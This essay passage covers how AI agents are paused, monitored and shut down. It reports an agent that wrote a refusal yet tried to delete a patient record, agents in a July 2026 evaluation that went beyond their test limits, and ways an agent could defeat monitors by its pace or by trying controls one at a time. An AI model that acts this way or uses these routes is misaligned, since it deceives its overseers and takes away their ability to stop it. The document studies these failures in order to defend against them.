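Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software package that runs the model's tool calls and offers controls such as a pause for human approval, cancellation and a time limit. Khan tested six widely used frameworks with small programs without a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program recorded when an action took effect and when the stop came.

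| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | nothing takes effect until a person decides | in all five frameworks with such a pause, another action from the same step went ahead |
| Resuming after approval | the agent does not repeat finished actions | two frameworks repeated an action from before the pause, and three did not |
| Cancellation | work in progress stops | in all six, some kinds of action took effect after the cancellation |
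| Time limit | nothing takes effect after the deadline | in three, an action took effect after the reported timeout; a fourth reported the timeout only when the action had finished |

The fault in the approval pause is the most serious. Suppose an agent proposes, in one step, to delete a customer's account, which needs a manager's approval, and to email the customer that the account has been deleted. The framework holds the deletion but sends the email before it lets the manager respond. If the manager refuses, however quickly, the customer has already received a false message.

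Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 actions due in later steps did. This pattern is consistent enough for a developer to predict which actions a pause will not stop.

In practice, this depends on whether a model proposes such actions together. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action. This rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not show.

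Khan's fix is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action must pass through before it takes effect. A held action stays held unless someone approves it. The gate blocks rejected actions, repeats of finished actions, and anything from a cancelled run. In tests, it blocked every type of violation on all six frameworks. It added about a millisecond to each change and refused no legitimate change in the customer-service tasks.

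The evidence for the gate is unusually strong for agent software. Khan used automated proof tools on a model of the gate's core, then compared that model with the working code over 12 million operations and found no difference. The comparison tests the code thoroughly but does not prove it correct. The guarantee also requires every action to go through the gate, as Ferrando's proof did. If a tool can write directly to a shared folder, the gate cannot control what it writes there.

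If nobody makes a decision, the gate blocks the action, as it would after a refusal. A reactor's control rods similarly drop when the current is lost. Khan's guarantee does not cover whether anyone ever makes the decision. Delaying a deletion hardly matters, but delaying a salary payment because the manager is on holiday does harm.

### Busy without making progress

Like NEAR's computers, an agent can fail while sending a steady stream of valid commands, which a watchdog timer does not detect.

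In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. One task was to calculate an average profit from a spreadsheet. In one run, the agent had the right answer within a few turns, then kept issuing the same command to read the file and calculate the answer again until it reached the experiment's ten-turn limit. A watchdog timer that triggers only when the agent stops issuing commands would not have detected this loop.

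In another run, the task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, but then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this safety drift. An operator who checked only the written answer would have recorded a refusal.

This study used only four tasks and models that are now old, so it shows that these failures occur but not how common they are in current agents. The researchers propose a supervising layer that compares an agent's stated intentions with its actions, tracks what it has already done and can force it to stop. They tested the layer by replaying the failures they had collected. It caught the violations and raised no false alarms on harmless cases, but the test was lenient because the design was based on those same failures.

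Under one rule, an agent counts as stuck after three identical tool calls in a row. Applying the rule takes little computation, but it would miss an agent that alternates between two useless calls, and it would flag an agent that is legitimately checking once a minute whether a backup has finished, on the third check.

A better test measures progress from outside the agent. For the migration, a separate program could count the records in the new database that match the old ones, and stop the agent if the count does not rise over its next 50 actions. This resembles a question-and-answer watchdog, because the agent cannot pass just by staying active. Progress is harder to count in many other tasks. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a software fault may read files for an hour before it finds anything.

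Simple caps on time, money or the number of actions still apply to software agents, and the cap of ten turns ended the spreadsheet run. These caps limit how much an agent can waste, but it can do a lot of harm without exceeding them.

### Monitors that depend on the agent's pace

Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each error and fades with time. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, shows that such a score can behave very differently depending on how fast the agent works. One version uses this rule, with the score capped at 1 and an alarm at 0.7:

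new score = old score × 2^(−t/150) + 0.15 if the action failed

Here t is the time in seconds since the last action, so the score halves every 150 seconds.

Modgil measured a typical gap of 1.53 seconds between actions in one agent. At that pace, five failures in a row bring the score to 0.74 and set off the alarm. If the score reaches its cap, it takes 77 seconds, or about 50 actions, without an error to fall below 0.7, so in practice the alarm stays on.

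Now suppose the agent acts once a minute. Even if every action fails, the score levels off at:

0.15 ÷ (1 − 2^(−60/150)) = about 0.62

The alarm never sounds. The monitor and the sequence of errors are the same in both cases, and only the pace has changed.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs with different gaps between actions. With no gap, once the alarm sounded in each run, it stayed on for nearly all of the remainder. With gaps of a minute or more, it never sounded. A machine's control loop repeats at an almost fixed rate, so its designers can set limits in seconds or in cycles and get the same result. But an agent's pace can change by a factor of ten or more when it waits for a slow test or a person's approval.

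Counting errors per action instead of per second removed this dependence on pace, but the alarm still sounded about 26 times in a typical run, too often to be useful. A third design raised an alarm only when the score first crossed the limit, which happened at most three times a run. But none of the designs reliably raised alarms at the moments when people reviewing the runs thought someone should step in. A count of actions also doesn't show how many seconds remain before harm.

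The 1.53-second figure comes from only 65 gaps, recorded while a small model worked on small programs. In a correction, Modgil reports that a commercial agent using larger models worked more slowly, and that in its shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to get stuck on.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models while it trains and tests them with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to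 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI described the same rule to members of Congress in a letter of 2 September, according to The Next Web (2026).

The rule rightly requires OpenAI's responders to act when in doubt, as a range safety officer must when green time has run out. The difficulty is that they have 30 minutes to decide, and an agent that acts every 1.53 seconds takes about 1,200 actions in that time. If the alert also took its full 30 minutes, the total would be about 2,350. A larger model that needs 15 seconds per action would still take 120 actions while the responders decided, and 100 such agents working at once would take 12,000.

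Chemical engineers have faced the same mismatch, and Akintoye and Harrow did not count an operator's alarm as protection where the process moved too fast for the operator to respond. By that standard, OpenAI's rule protects against harm that builds up over hours, such as an agent slowly copying private data, but not against a deletion that takes two seconds. Preventing the deletion requires a check before the action, like the checks on tool calls, or denying the agent permission to delete.

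Digital Trends, citing a Reuters account of the letter, reports that OpenAI is developing monitors whose response depends on how serious the problem is, and that the company eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in the worst cases.

OpenAI already has a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions in long sessions. The company says the monitor can pause a session without waiting for a person and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test its new safeguards, OpenAI chose, replayed and graded a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

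An automatic stop saves the half hour but makes false trips matter more. A monitor that watches 10,000 sessions a day and wrongly pauses 0.5% of them would cause 50 needless interruptions a day. Most users will tolerate these if each session can resume where it left off, but if each interruption leaves a migration half finished, they will press for a less sensitive monitor, or none. A company can therefore let software stop its agents more readily if it has designed their tasks to stop safely. Monitoring also uses computing power while it runs, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

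### An agent that works around its limits

OpenAI has reported that in July 2026 agents in one of its evaluations went beyond the limits of their test.

When a control blocks a software agent, the agent receives an error message and can use it to choose its next attempt. Component faults don't adapt to a safeguard's weaknesses in this way. A worn valve, for example, sticks at the same rate whether or not there is a second valve behind it.

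An agent that searches for a security flaw can find it much sooner than ordinary work would expose it. Suppose a test environment has 1,000 security settings and one of them is wrong. Ordinary work that relied on one random setting each day would take about 1,000 days on average, or nearly three years, to reach the wrong one. An agent that tried all the settings in turn, one every 1.53 seconds, would find it within 26 minutes.

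Adding controls helps less against an agent than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. If three independent controls each have one wrong setting in 1,000, a random event has a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting all three gaps. But an agent that can work on the controls one at a time needs at most 3,000 attempts, which take about 77 minutes. The two extra controls add about 51 minutes of delay, which helps only if a monitor notices the failed attempts and a person or an automated system stops the agent in that time.

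People disagree about how to describe such behaviour. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that, by most accounts, the system in July did what it had been directed to do and found security weaknesses on the way. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. The disagreement matters much more for training models than for designing safeguards, because a safeguard fails in the same way whether the program opposes it or treats it as an obstacle to finishing a task. In either case, a failure rate measured with random faults or well-behaved agents no longer applies, just as it did not apply when intruders installed Triton.

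The usual response is to put the controls where the agent cannot reach them. OpenAI's report on the incident recommends several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls. In practice, the agent's login should not be able to change its own permissions, edit the logs or connect to the computer that runs the monitor. The stop should remove the agent's access, so that it works without the agent's cooperation.

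This reply is convincing about the switch but less convincing about the decision to use it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A language model that judges an agent has to read what the agent wrote, so the agent has some influence over the verdict. The judging model may also share the agent's blind spots. Limits that need no judgment, such as the daily cap on refunds, avoid both problems.

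### Drills

An untested stop may not work, as happened with the trip breakers at Salem. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is doing nothing. The article recommends running the drill with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together. It also argues that telling an agent to stop achieves little while the agent can still use its tools.

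Staff could run a drill for the migration agent on a copy of the company's systems. They would start the agent, wait until it had submitted jobs to other computers, and give the order to stop. They would then try each of the agent's logins themselves and record when the last change reached any database. They would compare the time of that last change with the time to harm, since the agent's window may close long before that change, as Khan's results on cancellation show.

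The formula for testing a valve can also be used to decide how often to hold drills. Suppose that about once in five years, a change to the company's systems gives an agent some access that the stop procedure does not remove. With yearly drills, the procedure has such a gap 10% of the time on average (0.2 per year × 1 year ÷ 2). Monthly drills reduce this to under 1%. Companies that give their agents new tools every week can expect gaps to appear more often than once in five years.

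The response to the July incident shows how long a complete stop can take. OpenAI received its first alert on 19 July and stopped the evaluation soon after it began investigating. By 23 July it had reports that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. A drill can show beforehand whether an operator knows where all the copies are running.

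Drills test only whether staff can remove the access they know about. An agent that has obtained someone else's password would keep that access even if staff carried out the drill perfectly. OpenAI recommends using its own models to attack its systems continuously, which should find some of these gaps, depending on how capable the attacking models are.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law yet requires AI developers to be able to shut their systems down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require this. It was introduced in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to Congress's official record. On 26 November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

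The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

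Several provisions resemble older engineering practice. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as graded responses, including slowing a system down or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Incidents that would permit an order include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor.

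But the bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take. It would have inspectors verify that a company had carried out an emergency order, though it does not itself require drills beforehand. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July incident, which preceded the bill by days, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion still applies once an agent has left its test.

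Thierer doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop improving. His first objection is strong against the emergency order, because the Secretary must consult two other officials before giving it, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. It is weaker against the duty to maintain a working shutdown, because the company could use the shutdown without waiting for an order.

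Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu will by then be in the House Democratic leadership. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the new Congress and may find some Republican support for limits on AI. President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry.
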